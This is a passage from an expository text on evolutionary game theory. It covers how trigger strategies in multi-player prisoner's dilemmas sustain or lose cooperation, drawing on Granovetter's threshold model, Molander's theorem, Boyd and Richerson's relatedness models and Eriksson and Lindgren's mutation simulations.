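Eriksson and Lindgren form groups at random from a large population and measure a strategy's success by its average payoff over every group it might be in. Computing that average one group at a time takes 7,776 terms when n is 5 and almost 26 billion when n is 10. With the rule, the computation grows only as about the fourth power of n.

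In the smaller case, suppose that all six levels are equally common. Of the 7,776 ways to fill the five seats, 3,125 include no unconditional defector and lead to full cooperation. In another 1,296, exactly one in six, cooperation unravels completely. The remaining 43 per cent end in partial cooperation.

### A riot run backwards

The same arithmetic drives Granovetter's model of riots, but there it usually runs upwards. Let r(t) be the share of a crowd that is rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The people rioting at the next moment are those whose thresholds the present riot has reached, so

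r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. A trigger group follows the same equation, apart from the detail that players leave themselves out of the count. The riot halts at the first resting point on the way up, and the trigger group at the first one on the way down.

In both processes, one person can change the outcome, as the ten people with thresholds from 0 to 9 showed. Granovetter gave the same example with a crowd of 100, where changing one person's threshold reduces a riot by everyone to a riot by one person. He suggested that newspapers would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the other on a "demented troublemaker" watched by solid citizens. The two groups of five could be misread in the same way, since one ends with three people cooperating and the other with none, though four of their five members are the same.

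The average threshold is also a poor guide to how many people will join. Granovetter modeled 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25. About six people or fewer rioted as long as the standard deviation was below roughly 12.2, but just above that, nearly everyone did. He had no sociological explanation for the jump, which results purely from how the thresholds combine.

He also pointed out that chance alone can make crowds from the same city behave differently. If one person in a hundred has threshold 0, a random crowd of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such person, in which case no riot starts. The same calculation applies to trigger strategies. If one person in a hundred defects unconditionally, a random group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such person and cooperating fully. For a group of five, the chance is 95 per cent.

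Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from Schelling's earlier work on residential segregation, where it marks the point at which people leave a neighbourhood because enough others of their own colour have left. That threshold is closer to a trigger level than the threshold for joining a volleyball game is. Schelling also sketches how cooperation can decline near the end of his 1973 article, where he lets people differ and plots how many would prefer to cooperate at each level of cooperation. Wherever fewer people prefer to cooperate than are cooperating, some stop, which leads others to stop, and the number falls until it reaches a resting point.

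The people in that sketch leave because cooperating is no longer the better choice for them, whereas nobody can work out a player's trigger level from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

### The lowest level worth having

The payoffs determine which trigger levels are too low. A player who cooperates alongside j others does better than under universal defection when j/(n − 1) is greater than P. The viable coalition size k* is the smallest number of cooperators who gain in this way. Because k* counts the player as well as the j others, the lowest worthwhile trigger level is k* − 1, which does not depend on the temptation payoff T.

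In the group of ten, where k* is 4, the lowest worthwhile trigger level is 3. In the group of five, it is 2, because j has to exceed 1. A pair of cooperators in that group would earn exactly 0.25 each and gain nothing.

Only a player whose level is below k* − 1 can get stuck in a losing coalition. In a group of ten with three players at level 2 and seven unconditional defectors, each of the three sees two others cooperating, so all three continue. They earn 0.22 a round, less than the 0.25 they would earn if all three gave up, while the defectors earn 0.67. A level above k* − 1 gives no further protection, and it risks ending a coalition that was already profitable because the player holds out for a larger one.

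Level k* − 1 is also the one that can form a stable mixture with unconditional defectors, according to Molander's *The Prevalence of Free Riding* (1992).

A player can behave this way without knowing who cooperated or how many did, but must know the payoff when everyone defects. In one version of the model in *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele*, players cooperate at first and then keep cooperating only if their payoff in the last round was not negative, where zero is the payoff when everyone defects. With the payoffs used here, the equivalent rule is to keep cooperating as long as the last round's payoff was at least 0.25. In the group of ten, this rule is exactly s_3.

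### Thresholds in the payoffs

Biologists also write about "threshold games", in which the threshold is usually a property of the task. For example, a pack may need a certain number of hunters to bring down large prey. *The evolution of n-player cooperation* (Bach, Helvik and Christiansen, 2006) uses this kind of group foraging as its example. In its model, the members of a group get a collective benefit only if enough of them cooperate. Individuals either cooperate or defect, regardless of what the others did before.

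Even with three players, the model behaves in a way that two-player games do not. If the benefit of cooperation is too small relative to the sacrifice it requires, defectors take over the whole population. Once that ratio passes a critical point, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors suddenly becomes possible. Even then, a few cooperators can't establish themselves in a population of defectors, because cooperators die out below a certain share.

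The payoffs in Eriksson and Lindgren's model have no such step in them. Each extra cooperator adds the same amount, and defecting always pays more. But a population of trigger strategies produces a step of its own. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* shows this for a repeated game between unconditional defectors and players who share one trigger level, and *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) proves the result equivalent to a threshold game. The group of five illustrates it. Let every player be either s_2 or s_5, and compare what a newcomer would earn per round in the long run with each strategy:

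| Other s_2 players in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer uses s_2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Newcomer uses s_5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.1875 | 1.5 |

With no more than one other s_2 player, cooperation collapses whatever the newcomer chooses, so the choice makes no difference. With three or four, the others cooperate regardless, and the newcomer does better by exploiting them. With two, the middle column, the others give up on their own but continue if the newcomer joins them, and joining doubles the newcomer's payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. The conditional strategy beats defection only in this case, so any advantage it has in a mixed population depends on how often such groups form.

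In a game of limited length, the first round also counts toward the total payoff. A player with s_2 in a group of defectors cooperates once without benefit, so s_5 would then do better in the first two columns.

### Counting, slips and the first round

The procedure assumes that players count correctly. Schelling made a similar assumption and warned that it was a special case, often an easy one to deal with. You can see who has snow tyres, but not who has been vaccinated, and people can hide a loaded gun. Even small errors can matter. Suppose that everyone in the group with levels 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 misses one cooperator when counting. After the player at level 4 has left, the two at level 2 each see two others but count only one, so they leave too. The player at level 1 is then alone and stops cooperating. Granovetter treats a shared misjudgment as harmless to his theory, because one can correct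 for it by shifting all the thresholds. This works here too, but the shift takes this group from three cooperators to none.

Each player also gives all the others equal weight. In one of Granovetter's variants, a friend counts as much as two strangers, so someone who needs half of the crowd to be rioting will join when only 48 out of 100 are, if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among them. By the same reasoning, a player whose friends had left could abandon a coalition that was still large enough for everybody else.

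The second assumption is that nobody defects by mistake. Suppose the three cooperators at levels 1, 2 and 2 have settled down, and one of the level 2 players slips and defects once. In the next round, the other level 2 player stops, having seen only one cooperator, and the one who slipped resumes, having seen two. The two then swap places every round without end, as two tit-for-tat players would. If withdrawal were permanent, the same slip would end all cooperation within a few rounds. Without errors, permanent and reversible withdrawal are indistinguishable, so a model that leaves errors out doesn't have to choose between them.

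The last assumption, that everyone willing to cooperate on any terms does so in the first round, favors cooperation. The group at levels 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 could also rest at universal defection, since nobody in it will cooperate alone. Eriksson and Lindgren note that their procedure always finds the resting point with the most cooperators. A trigger group, as they define it, can start cooperating without the instigator at threshold 0 that a riot needs. The family does not include a cautious player who would cooperate with two others but waits to see them do it first, and a group of five such players would never start cooperating.

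## How trigger strategies spread when they are rare

A player with a trigger strategy cooperates in the first round without knowing whether anyone else will. This doesn't lower the player's payoff in Eriksson and Lindgren's endless game, but it does in a game that ends, and the first few players to adopt the strategy lose the most.

A single s_3 player in a group with nine unconditional defectors earns 0 in the first round, when defecting would have earned 0.25, and each defector earns 0.39. The player sees that nobody else cooperated and defects from the second round on, so everyone then earns 0.25 per round. At the end, the player has 0.25 less than each member of a group that contained only defectors, however many rounds the game lasted.

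Three groupmates with the same strategy would solve the problem, because four cooperators each earn 0.33 per round. But if one person in a thousand uses s_3 and groups of ten form at random, only about one user in twelve million has three or more such groupmates. Selection therefore removes the strategy, even though a group of its users would do better than a group of defectors.

Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, give two reasons why a theory of human cooperation has to explain how conditional cooperation spreads when it is rare. First, it is very rare among other primates, so our ancestors probably began without it. Second, repeated play can stabilise almost any behaviour, including spite, so showing that cooperation would last does not explain how it arose.

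### How relatives solve the problem in pairs

The usual explanation is that people with a rare strategy meet each other more often than they would by chance. If children stay near their parents, neighbours will often have inherited the same strategy. Relatedness, r, measures this effect. For a rare strategy, r is the average share of a user's partners who also use it. It is zero in a randomly mixed population, one half between full siblings and one eighth between first cousins.

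In the two-player game with δ = 0.9, a player using grim trigger expects 10 with a like-minded partner and 2.25 with a defector. Defectors expect 2.5, because almost none of them ever meets a trigger player. Grim trigger therefore spreads from rarity if

10r + 2.25(1 − r) > 2.5,

which requires r to be only a little over 0.03. In a game of 101 rounds, r needs to be just 0.003. In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used this argument to explain how tit for tat could get started. Boyd and colleagues are not sure that it is the right explanation even for pairs, since it seems to apply to many animals that live in groups, and reciprocity is very rare among them.

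### Soft and hard strategies

In a larger group, a rare cooperator may need several companions at once. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, was among the first to work out the consequences. He extended tit for tat to groups as a range of strategies, from the "softest" (trigger level s_1), which keeps cooperating if one other player does, to the "hardest" (s_{n−1}), which does so only if all the others do. As Eriksson and Lindgren did later, he averaged the payoffs over separate two-player games. In each generation, the population splits into random groups, whose members play, reproduce according to their payoffs and mix again.

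None of Joshi's strategies can spread among defectors from a very small share. Each has to reach some starting share first, by chance or because its users cluster together. He compared these starting shares for many payoffs. In one of his cases, groups of five play five rounds with T = 1, R = 0.65, P = 0.05 and S = 0:

| Strategy | Share it needs before it spreads | Where it then settles |
|---|---|---|
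| Softest, s_1 | 5 per cent | 12 per cent, alongside defectors |
| Hardest, s_4 | 55 per cent | Takes over completely |

The softest strategy starts easily because two users in a group are enough to keep cooperation going. As it spreads and more groups contain two or more users, more defectors end up in groups where others keep cooperating whatever they do. These defectors earn more than the cooperators, which stops the strategy from growing. The hardest strategy lets a defector profit for only one round, but in a group of five it needs all five members to use it. If half the population uses it, only one user in 16 is in such a group. In groups of ten, the figure would be one in 512.

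Joshi also found that a strategy can be too tolerant. When the payoff for mutual defection is high, a very tolerant player stays in coalitions that are not worth having, and a mix of such players and defectors cannot last. Group size still matters when the trigger level is set as a share of the group. A strategy that requires half of the others to cooperate has an advantage over defection only in groups where exactly half of the others share it, and that becomes less likely as groups grow. The chance that exactly half of six, eight or ten players share a strategy is at most 31, 27 and 25 per cent respectively.

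He suggested that a population might get the benefits of both kinds if a soft strategy established itself first, a harder one then invaded the mixture, and so on until the defectors were gone. This happened in his model when groups of four played exactly two rounds with R = 0.85 and P = 0.05. The harder player sees a defector in the first round, stops cooperating, and exploits the more tolerant players in the second and last round. But the sequence occurred only in an extremely small range of payoffs, and never when the game ended at random. In random-length games with three players, the harder strategy could invade at exactly the payoffs where the softer one cannot coexist with defectors.

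### Boyd and Richerson's model

In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson published a model with the same range of strategies and added relatedness. The model became the standard reference for the view that reciprocity does not work in large groups.

Their game is a public goods game, in which each contribution costs the giver something and the whole group shares the benefit equally. In the group of ten, a contribution that costs 0.36 and is worth 1.11 to the group reproduces the running payoffs with T = 1.25 instead of 1.5. The lower T does not matter while cooperators are rare, because they never get to exploit anybody. After each round, the game continues with a constant probability. Each other member of a rare cooperator's group has the same strategy with probability r, independently of the others.

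Let L be the expected number of rounds after the first, and let Pr(j) be the chance that j of the others share the rare cooperator's strategy, s_k. With R = 1 and S = 0 the strategy spreads if

(r − P) + L × Σ Pr(j) × (j/(n − 1) − P) > 0,

where the sum runs over the values of j from k upwards. The first term is the average gain or loss in the first round, compared with universal defection. The second term adds the later rounds, which make a difference only in groups where at least k others have the strategy.

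Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. Like Joshi, they also found a conflict between tolerant and strict strategies. Tolerant strategies need fewer companions and can start to spread at a lower relatedness, but defectors exploit them. Strict strategies keep defectors from profiting, but their users seldom find enough companions for the strategy to start spreading. If r is small, Pr(j), the chance of finding j companions through independent draws, is tiny when j is large, and more rounds do little to make up for it.

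### Why independent draws understate relatedness

Boyd later rejected the assumption of independent draws, calling it "inadequate" in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (Boyd and Schonmann, 2019). Relatives share strategies because they have common ancestors, and those ancestors often left other descendants in the same group. If one of your groupmates shares your strategy, the next is therefore more likely to share it too.

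Boyd and his co-authors replaced independent draws with the island model, a standard model in population genetics in which many groups exchange a few migrants each generation. Over time, some groups accumulate many copies of a rare strategy by chance while most have none, even though average relatedness can be the same as with independent draws.

In groups of ten with r = 0.07, a rare cooperator has 0.63 fellow cooperators on average, under both independent draws and the island model. The chance of having at least three is 2 per cent with independent draws and 5 per cent in the island model. The difference is proportionally much larger for a strict strategy that needs at least seven, where the chance is about one in four million with independent draws and one in five thousand in the island model.

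The table gives the lowest relatedness at which a trigger strategy can spread, using the running payoffs and 100 rounds after the first:

| Group size | Trigger level | Independent draws | Island model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 13 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Very large | A third of the others | 0.25 | 0.08 |

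With independent draws, the share of a rare cooperator's companions who also cooperate is always close to r in very large groups. If r is below one third, a trigger level of one third is almost never met. The strategy can then spread only if r exceeds 0.25. Above that value, cooperating in the first round brings a net benefit on average, so even unconditional cooperators spread and the trigger makes no difference. In the island model, a few groups contain many cooperators however large the groups are, and the gains in these groups can outweigh the losses in all the others.

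For the same reason, relatedness alone does not determine whether a rare trigger strategy spreads. Hamilton's rule holds that altruism spreads if relatedness, r, times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the giver. The simple form of the rule works when benefits are additive. With a trigger strategy they are not, because one more cooperator may have no effect on later rounds or may keep the whole group cooperating. At a conference in 1982, Hamilton told Boyd that he would be quite happy if his rule held only for weak selection and additive effects.

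### A formula for large groups

Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, used the island model to derive a short formula for the relatedness that a trigger strategy needs. The formula is for large groups with low relatedness and weak selection.

Let v_x be a cooperator's gain in one round, compared with universal defection, when a fraction x of the group cooperates. Two values matter. The gain when exactly the threshold fraction θ cooperates, v_θ, must be positive. The gain for a cooperator who is almost alone, v_0, is negative. With the running payoffs, v_θ is θ − 0.25 and v_0 is −0.25.

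In the island model, the probability density of the fraction x around a rare cooperator is

l(1 − x)^(l − 1), where l = 1/r − 1.

The average of x is then r. Cooperation continues after the first round if x is at least θ, which happens with probability (1 − θ)^l.

When r is small, l is large and the density falls steeply. Most rare cooperators are nearly alone, so their average result in the first round is close to v_0. Most of those whose groups reach the threshold only just reach it, so their average gain in each later round is close to v_θ. In a game of M rounds, the gains and losses balance when

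(M − 1)(1 − θ)^l v_θ = −v_0.

Taking logarithms, solving for l and using r = 1/(1 + l) gives

r ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / [ln((M − 1)v_θ/(−v_0)) − ln(1 − θ)].

Suppose M is 101 and the gain at the threshold equals the loss from cooperating alone, so v_θ = −v_0. The logarithm in the denominator is then ln 100, or 4.61. For θ = 0.4, −ln(1 − θ) is 0.51, and r is 0.51/5.12, or about 0.10. For θ = 0.8, −ln(1 − θ) is 1.61, and r is 1.61/6.21, or about 0.26. In both cases, one in every hundred rare cooperators is in a group that goes on cooperating, and its gains over the next hundred rounds offset the first-round losses of all hundred.

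The required relatedness falls only slowly as rounds are added, because M appears inside a logarithm. For θ = 0.4, it is 0.19 with 10 rounds, 0.10 with about 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. The payoffs also appear only inside the logarithm, so they matter little in long games as long as v_θ is positive. The threshold matters much more. The required relatedness approaches 1 as θ does, so a strategy that tolerates no defectors can't spread this way in a large group.

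The formula somewhat overstates the requirement because it ignores the extra gains in groups that exceed the threshold. With the running payoffs and a threshold of one third, it gives 0.10, but the exact figure is 0.08 for very large groups and 0.07 for groups of forty.

Schonmann and Boyd (2016) published a revised version under the same title, which turns the formula around to give the number of rounds needed:

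M > (−v_0/v_θ) × [(1 − θ)^(−l) − 1].

If relatedness (r) is 0.07 and v_θ = −v_0, a threshold of 20 per cent requires 18 rounds, 25 per cent requires 45, 40 per cent requires 887, and 50 per cent requires 10,015. The number of rounds also changes sharply with small changes in relatedness. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it falls from 174 to 12 as r rises from 0.02 to 0.04.

### When cooperative groups cannot grow

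These results assume that groups whose members do well leave more descendants, which may not hold if each group lives on a fixed amount of land. The cooperators' extra children then compete mainly with one another for the same places, which cancels the benefit of cooperation. Migration helps because a successful group can send its surplus members elsewhere. The outcome depends on whether migration or local crowding does more to keep groups near their usual size.

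Schonmann and Boyd added a correction for crowding to the formula and tested it with simulations of 100,000 groups. In one setting, groups of about 80 exchanged 5 per cent of their members each generation, the threshold was 20 per cent and relatedness was about 0.12. The formula predicted that cooperators would need 9 rounds to spread, and the simulation gave 7.7. When local limits on group size were five times as strong, no number of rounds was enough in either the formula or the simulation.

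The formula was less accurate when relatedness was very low. With a threshold of 10 per cent, groups of 200 and a relatedness of 0.027, it predicted 31 rounds, while the simulation gave 43. Schonmann and Boyd attributed the inaccuracy to chance, which can outweigh weak selection while a strategy is still rare.

### Could it have happened among hunter-gatherers?

The hunter-gatherer model of Boyd and colleagues asks whether people in small foraging societies were related closely enough. They assume that people live in bands of 10 to 50 within a larger population that shares a language and culture, and that the members of a band are a random sample of that population. What matters is then the relatedness within the larger population, which depends on its size N and on the fraction m of newcomers in each generation:

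r ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nm).

The anthropologist Joseph Birdsell's classic account describes such societies as having 500 people and 5 per cent newcomers, which makes r about 0.02. Genetic studies of living foragers have estimated r at 0.01 and 0.07. The 2016 calculations show that rare trigger strategies spread easily at some values in this range and can hardly spread at all at others.

In a band of ten where three cooperators are enough to keep cooperation going, a rare trigger strategy can spread at fairly low relatedness if people interact more than about 100 times. Boyd and colleagues consider that many interactions plausible for food sharing, but less so for warfare. If relatedness is at the upper end of the estimates, a few interactions are enough. In a band of forty that needs ten cooperators, the strategy cannot begin to spread at a relatedness of 0.01, but it can under plausible conditions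 at 0.07.

If eight out of ten must cooperate, trigger strategies need about 100 rounds to spread when rare, even at a relatedness of 0.1. If 32 out of 40 must cooperate, they need an implausibly large number of rounds.

Greater tolerance does not always help a trigger strategy spread. If a contribution is worth only twice its cost, cooperators gain only when at least half of the group cooperates. A strategy that requires only a quarter of the group to cooperate then has a trigger level below k* − 1, and in the band of forty it cannot spread, however many rounds are played.

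Boyd and colleagues conclude that trigger strategies could have spread if bands were small and relatedness was above about 0.05, but only if the strategies were tolerant. They describe their assumptions as the best case for cooperation, because cooperative populations can grow. They also assume weak selection. If selection were strong, strategies would compete mainly within each population, where bands form at random and cooperators are no more likely than others to be grouped with cooperators.

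Schonmann and Boyd's conclusion does not explain widespread cooperation, because tolerant strategies settle into mixtures in which most people contribute nothing. They compare this with public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of its listeners pay for. But among the Turkana of East Africa, nearly all men take part in warfare, though no formal institutions force them to. Schonmann and Boyd therefore suspect that people cooperate widely because a minority is willing to punish those who don't.

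### Graded contributions and human intelligence

Other replies to Boyd and Richerson change the strategies instead of the way groups form. All the strategies described so far either cooperate fully or not at all, but Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, let players vary how much they contribute.

Graded responses allow a compromise between tolerance and strictness. Suppose that nine players in a group of ten contribute fully in the first round and then match the average of what the others gave in the previous round, while the tenth never contributes. The nine players' contributions fall by a ninth each round, halving in about six rounds. Under s_9, cooperation would end after the first round, while under s_8 it would continue forever and the defector would keep benefiting from it.

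Takezawa and Price found that graded reciprocity can take over from a much wider range of starting mixtures than all-or-nothing reciprocity can, and that relatedness helps it more. It still had difficulty spreading among defectors, because a lone graded reciprocator contributes in the first round and gets no response. It could realistically spread among them only when cooperation was nearly as productive as a dilemma allows, so that contributors got back almost all of their own contributions.

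*The evolution of reciprocity in sizable human groups* (2009) models a prisoner's dilemma that a group plays for a fixed number of rounds. It argues that human intelligence can strengthen selection between groups enough to make cooperation evolutionarily stable in large ones. This would explain why humans are an exception among animals, but the stability of cooperation once it is common does not show how the first cooperators fared.

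Powers and Lehmann (2016) are more sceptical. In *When is bigger better?*, they review many proposed explanations of large-scale cooperation and argue that several would quickly stop working as groups grow. Reciprocity depends on people responding to what others did, and they expect this response to weaken rapidly with group size under realistic assumptions about how information travels. Models of trigger strategies avoid this problem by assuming that every player knows how many of the others cooperated. That is plausible in a band of ten people who share food, but in a population of thousands, few people would notice a single defection. Even if everyone had an accurate count, one defection would seldom be enough to cross anyone's trigger level.

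## Which trigger levels last, and what mutation changes

In an endless game, a rare cooperator's loss in the first round doesn't count, so trigger strategies can get started easily. It is harder to tell how much cooperation remains after selection has acted on all the trigger levels for a long time.

### Free riding in a group of three

Three is the smallest group in which one player can defect while the others go on cooperating with each other. Suppose that a share x of the population uses s_1 and everyone else is an unconditional defector, s_3. Groups of three form at random and the payoffs are the usual ones (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0.25 and S = 0). A newcomer's long-run payoff per round depends on the two partners:

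| The two partners | Chance | Newcomer uses s_1 | Newcomer uses s_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both s_1 | x² | 1 | 1.5 |
| One s_1, one s_3 | 2x(1 − x) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both s_3 | (1 − x)² | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, an s_1 newcomer and the s_1 partner keep each other cooperating and earn 0.5 each, although the defector exploits both of them. If the newcomer defects instead, the partner is alone and gives up. Averaging over the rows, and writing T and P as symbols, gives

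payoff of s_1 = x + P(1 − x)²

payoff of s_3 = Tx² + P(1 − x²).

The first minus the second is x[(1 − 2P) − (T − 2P)x]. If P is below one half, this is positive when x is small and negative when x is close to one. The conditional cooperators therefore spread when they are rare and lose ground when they are common, and their share settles at

x = (1 − 2P)/(T − 2P).

With the usual payoffs, x is one half. Then one group in eight cooperates fully, three in eight have two cooperators and a free rider, and cooperation collapses in the other half. Everyone's average payoff is 0.5625, a little over half of what they would get if everyone cooperated.

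The other two trigger levels can't enter this mixture. A rare s_2 player cooperates only when both partners do, which happens a quarter of the time, and averages 0.4375. A rare unconditional cooperator averages 0.5, because it cooperates even when both partners defect.

### Molander's theorem

Molander extended this analysis to groups of any size. For the payoffs used here, his theorem shows that if P lies between (k − 1)/(n − 1) and k/(n − 1), where k is any whole number from 1 to n − 2, the population can come to rest in one of two ways. One is a mixture of s_k and unconditional defectors, which is evolutionarily stable. The other is a mixture of s_0 to s_{n−1} in which everyone cooperates, and this mixture is not evolutionarily stable.

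The level k in the stable mixture is the lowest one worth having, k* − 1, and no other level can invade. A rare player with a higher level gets the same payoff as a defector in most groups, but it cooperates in the groups with the most cooperators, where defecting would give a higher payoff. A rare unconditional cooperator loses by cooperating alone. Players with levels between 0 and k get the same payoff as s_k players while they are very rare, because they stop cooperating whenever the s_k players around them do. But when several of them meet, they sustain a coalition too small to be worth having, so they cannot spread.

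A population of cooperators can resist defectors as long as enough of its members are strict. In the group of three, suppose everyone uses either s_1 or s_2. A rare defector earns 1.5 if both partners use s_1 and 0.25 otherwise, so it does worse than the cooperators as long as less than about 77 per cent of the population uses s_1. But both kinds of cooperator earn 1, so their shares can drift, as the shares of grim trigger and unconditional cooperation can in pairs. If the share of s_1 drifts above about 77 per cent, defectors can invade.

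If P is above (n − 2)/(n − 1), only a cooperative population can last. In a group of three, this threshold is one half. Two cooperators grouped with a defector earn 0.5 each, so when P is above one half they would do better if everyone defected. The strictest cooperators, s_2, earn 1 when they meet two of their own kind and P otherwise. A defector among them always earns P, so s_2 spreads from any starting share.

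With two players, (n − 2)/(n − 1) is zero, so every prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs falls in this last category. A defector in a pair has nobody left to exploit once its only partner stops cooperating. Molander concluded that two-person games favour cooperation in a way that larger games do not, and that cooperation would arise spontaneously in groups less often than much of the literature suggested.

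### Why cooperators become scarce

As groups grow, the share of cooperators in the stable mixture falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the average payoff approaches P. Where P lies within its interval also affects the share, so it makes sense to compare groups in which 0.25 is exactly in the middle:

| Group size | Trigger level in the mixture | Share of the population using it | Average payoff |
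|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50 per cent | 0.563 |
| 7 | 2 | 13 per cent | 0.270 |
| 11 | 3 | 7 per cent | 0.252 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.5 per cent | 0.250 |

As in the group of five earlier, an s_k player earns more than a defector only in groups where exactly k of the others also use s_k. The gain is k/(n − 1) − P, which can't exceed 1/(n − 1). In groups with more than k such partners, the player earns substantially less by cooperating than by defecting. In the group of eleven, for example, the gain is 0.05 and the loss with four others cooperating is 0.35.

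For the two strategies to earn the same, groups with a surplus of cooperators must therefore be much rarer than groups with exactly enough, by a factor that grows with n. The chance of one more cooperator in a group depends on x, so x must shrink at about the same rate. Cooperation survives only in groups where at least about a quarter of the members are cooperators, and such groups then become extremely rare.

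### Slow recovery

Molander assumed that mutations are rare enough that the population always returns to equilibrium before the next one arrives. Eriksson and Lindgren questioned this assumption. They calculated how fast the stable mixture recovers after a small disturbance and found that recovery becomes arbitrarily slow as P approaches the upper end of its interval, k/(n − 1).

The group of three shows how strong the effect is. With T = 1.5 and a tenth of the population replaced in each generation, the time in which selection halves a small disturbance is:

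| P | Share of s_1 at rest | Generations to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 per cent | 31 |
| 0.45 | 17 per cent | 239 |
| 0.49 | 4 per cent | about 4,600 |

Selection removes stray s_2 players at the same rate. If one newborn in 10,000 mutates, with each of the four strategies equally likely, s_2 makes up about 0.01 per cent of the population when P is 0.25. When P is 0.49, s_2 would build up to nearly 2 per cent, almost half the share of s_1, so the population would no longer really be a mixture of two strategies.

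### Adding a steady supply of mutants

To study frequent mutation, Eriksson and Lindgren let a fraction μ of each generation's offspring switch to a strategy chosen at random from all n + 1, including the one they started with. With x, f, f̄ and ε as before, a strategy's next share is

x′ = x + ε(f/f̄ − 1)x + εμ(1/(n + 1) − (f/f̄)x).

The last term adds an equal share of the mutants to each strategy and subtracts the mutants among that strategy's own offspring. It matters most when all payoffs are close to the average, because selection is then weak.

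The groups form at random, so cooperators cannot gain by living near one another, and any extra cooperation in the model with mutation must come from something else. Lindgren and J. Johansson had earlier studied the effect of living near other cooperators in a chapter on the coevolution of strategies in the n-person prisoner's dilemma, published in Crutchfield and Schuster's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2003). Eriksson and Lindgren, who date the chapter to 2001, cite it for strategies with a longer memory and for games on a grid, where each player belongs to several overlapping groups and stable clusters of cooperators can form.

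Their fast method of calculating payoffs uses the probability that a group settles at i cooperators, for each possible i. This probability has one part for the cooperators and another for the defectors. For example, if a group of five settles at three cooperators, one of whom uses s_0, then two of the other four must have levels below 3, in any combination. The remaining two must have levels of 4 or 5, and at least one must be at level 5, an unconditional defector, or all five would cooperate. A short recursion gives the defectors' part for any group size. A strategy's payoff is the sum, over all i, of the probability of settling at i cooperators times the payoff the strategy earns there.

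### Groups of four

For groups of four, Eriksson and Lindgren set μ at 0.0001 and ran the model for T from 1 to 2 and P from 0 to 1. They started each run with only unconditional defectors and measured cooperation by the long-run average payoff.

Payoffs were high over much of the range but low in two regions. In the first, which lies within P < 1/3, the population consisted mostly of s_1 and s_4. In the second, between 1/3 and 2/3, it consisted mostly of s_2 and s_4. These are Molander's mixtures, with a few mutants at other levels. A ridge of high payoffs, where recovery is slowest, separated the two regions. On the ridge, the population contained significant numbers of every strategy except the unconditional defector, and it oscillated for some payoffs.

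When the simulations began with everyone using s_3, the strictest cooperative level, cooperation survived in most of the second region and in parts of the first. The same payoffs and mutation rate can thus lead to a mostly cooperative population or a mostly defecting one, depending on the strategies it starts with.

Above P = 2/3, the cooperative population became fully stable, which it is not in Molander's analysis. The difference arises because mutation keeps introducing a few defectors. Without defectors, s_0 to s_3 all earn the same. With one defector in the group, the other three can earn at most 2/3 each by continuing to cooperate, which is less than P. The s_3 player stops cooperating at once and never does worse than a more tolerant player would in its place, so selection favours strictness.

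The average payoff is an imperfect measure of cooperation at this end of the range, because universal defection yields P. If P were 0.9, a population in which nobody cooperates would average 0.9. This is less of a problem in the two low regions and on the ridge between them.

### Cycles in groups of six

The oscillations are clearest in groups of six. Eriksson and Lindgren describe a run with T = 1.6, P = 0.33 and μ = 0.0001. Since P is between 0.2 and 0.4, Molander's stable mixture consists of s_2 and s_6, with about 12 per cent of the population using s_2 and an average payoff of 0.34.

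The population does not stay there. Most of the time it consists of cooperators with different trigger levels and hardly any defectors. Mutation slowly changes the proportions until defectors can profit, and s_6 quickly comes to dominate. The population moves close to the mixture of s_2 and s_6. Then s_5 begins to replace s_6, and in a sharp transition s_5 and s_2 take over and the defectors almost vanish. Cycle length is roughly proportional to 1/(εμ), which here is 100,000 generations, while the breakdown lasts only a few hundred generations.

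The cooperative phase ends because tolerant strategies build up. While defectors are scarce, all the cooperating levels earn almost the same, and mutation pushes them towards equal shares. Whether defectors can then invade depends on the temptation payoff T. In a group of three with P = 0.25, a defector entering a population split equally between s_0, s_1 and s_2 earns 0.94 and fails to spread if T is 1.5, but earns 1.06 and spreads if T is 1.7.

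Defectors lose their dominance because selection barely acts on the strictest cooperators, s_5, while defection is common. An s_5 player stops cooperating as soon as it sees a defector, and from then on it earns what a defector would. It behaves differently from a defector only when all five partners cooperate. In the mixture of s_2 and s_6, only about one in 46,000 random sets of five partners consists entirely of s_2 players. Selection alone would need about 180,000 generations to halve a small share of s_5 players, and mutation adds new ones much faster than selection removes them.

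Once there are about three s_5 players for every five s_2 players, defectors earn less than s_5 players. When a defector joins five cooperators, the s_5 players among them stop cooperating, and too often this leaves too few cooperators to keep the s_2 players cooperating. An s_5 player in the same place earns 1 in every round. This advantage grows as cooperators become more common, which is why the recovery is so abrupt.

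Eriksson and Lindgren varied the mutation rate μ from 0.00001 to 0.001 for the same group size and T. In the lower and middle part of each interval of P, the population settled into Molander's mixture. In the upper part, it cycled or settled into a mixture of more than two strategies, and the average payoff was higher. A higher mutation rate extended the upper part downwards, so fewer of Molander's mixtures remained at 0.001.

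### The same drift in pairs

In pairs, there are only three trigger levels, s_0, s_1 and s_2. Modellers have studied close variants of these in more detail than the larger sets of levels in bigger groups.

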